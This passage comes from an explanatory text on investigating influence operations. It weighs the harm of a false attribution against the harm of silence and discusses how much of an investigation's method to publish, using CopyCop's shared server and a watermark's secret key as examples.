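False accusations hurt people who have no part in an operation. Naming the Social Research Center's local staff as Russian agents, for example, would have punished people who had apparently been deceived. A wrong attribution also helps the real operator, who can cite it to cast doubt on a correct one later. The harm of silence is harder to see because its victims often never learn of it. Voters go on trusting an invented reporter, and a dissident under surveillance keeps using the same phone.

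An investigator who puts the probability of the allegation against the agency at 62% usually has options between a full accusation and silence. They can publish what is certain, such as the five non-existent journalists, without naming the agency. They can report the accounts privately to the platform or warn the likely targets. They can also put the allegation to the agency, which may offer an innocent explanation. A vote in two days is a good reason to publish the certain part at once, but it does not justify guessing at the sponsor, because an accused party would have no time to answer.

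Publishing methods involves a similar trade-off. Operators can adapt to what they read, as CopyCop's operators probably did, so every published clue may be less useful in the next investigation. But if the method stays secret, other investigators cannot use it to find the rest of the network, a court cannot test the result, and a mistaken accusation is much harder to expose.

Choosing when to publish and how much detail to include can ease this conflict. Error rates and validation data give an operator little help, so there is seldom a good reason to withhold them. Account names and domains are most sensitive during the investigation and most useful to others after the platform has acted. Evidence that is hard for an operator to change, such as payments, staff and long-used servers, loses less value when published than a favourite phrase, which is easy to drop. CopyCop's shared server, for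 example, could still be found more than a year after the first reports. Some details are better shown only to a court or an independent examiner, especially a watermark's secret key, which would let anyone who had it forge the watermark.
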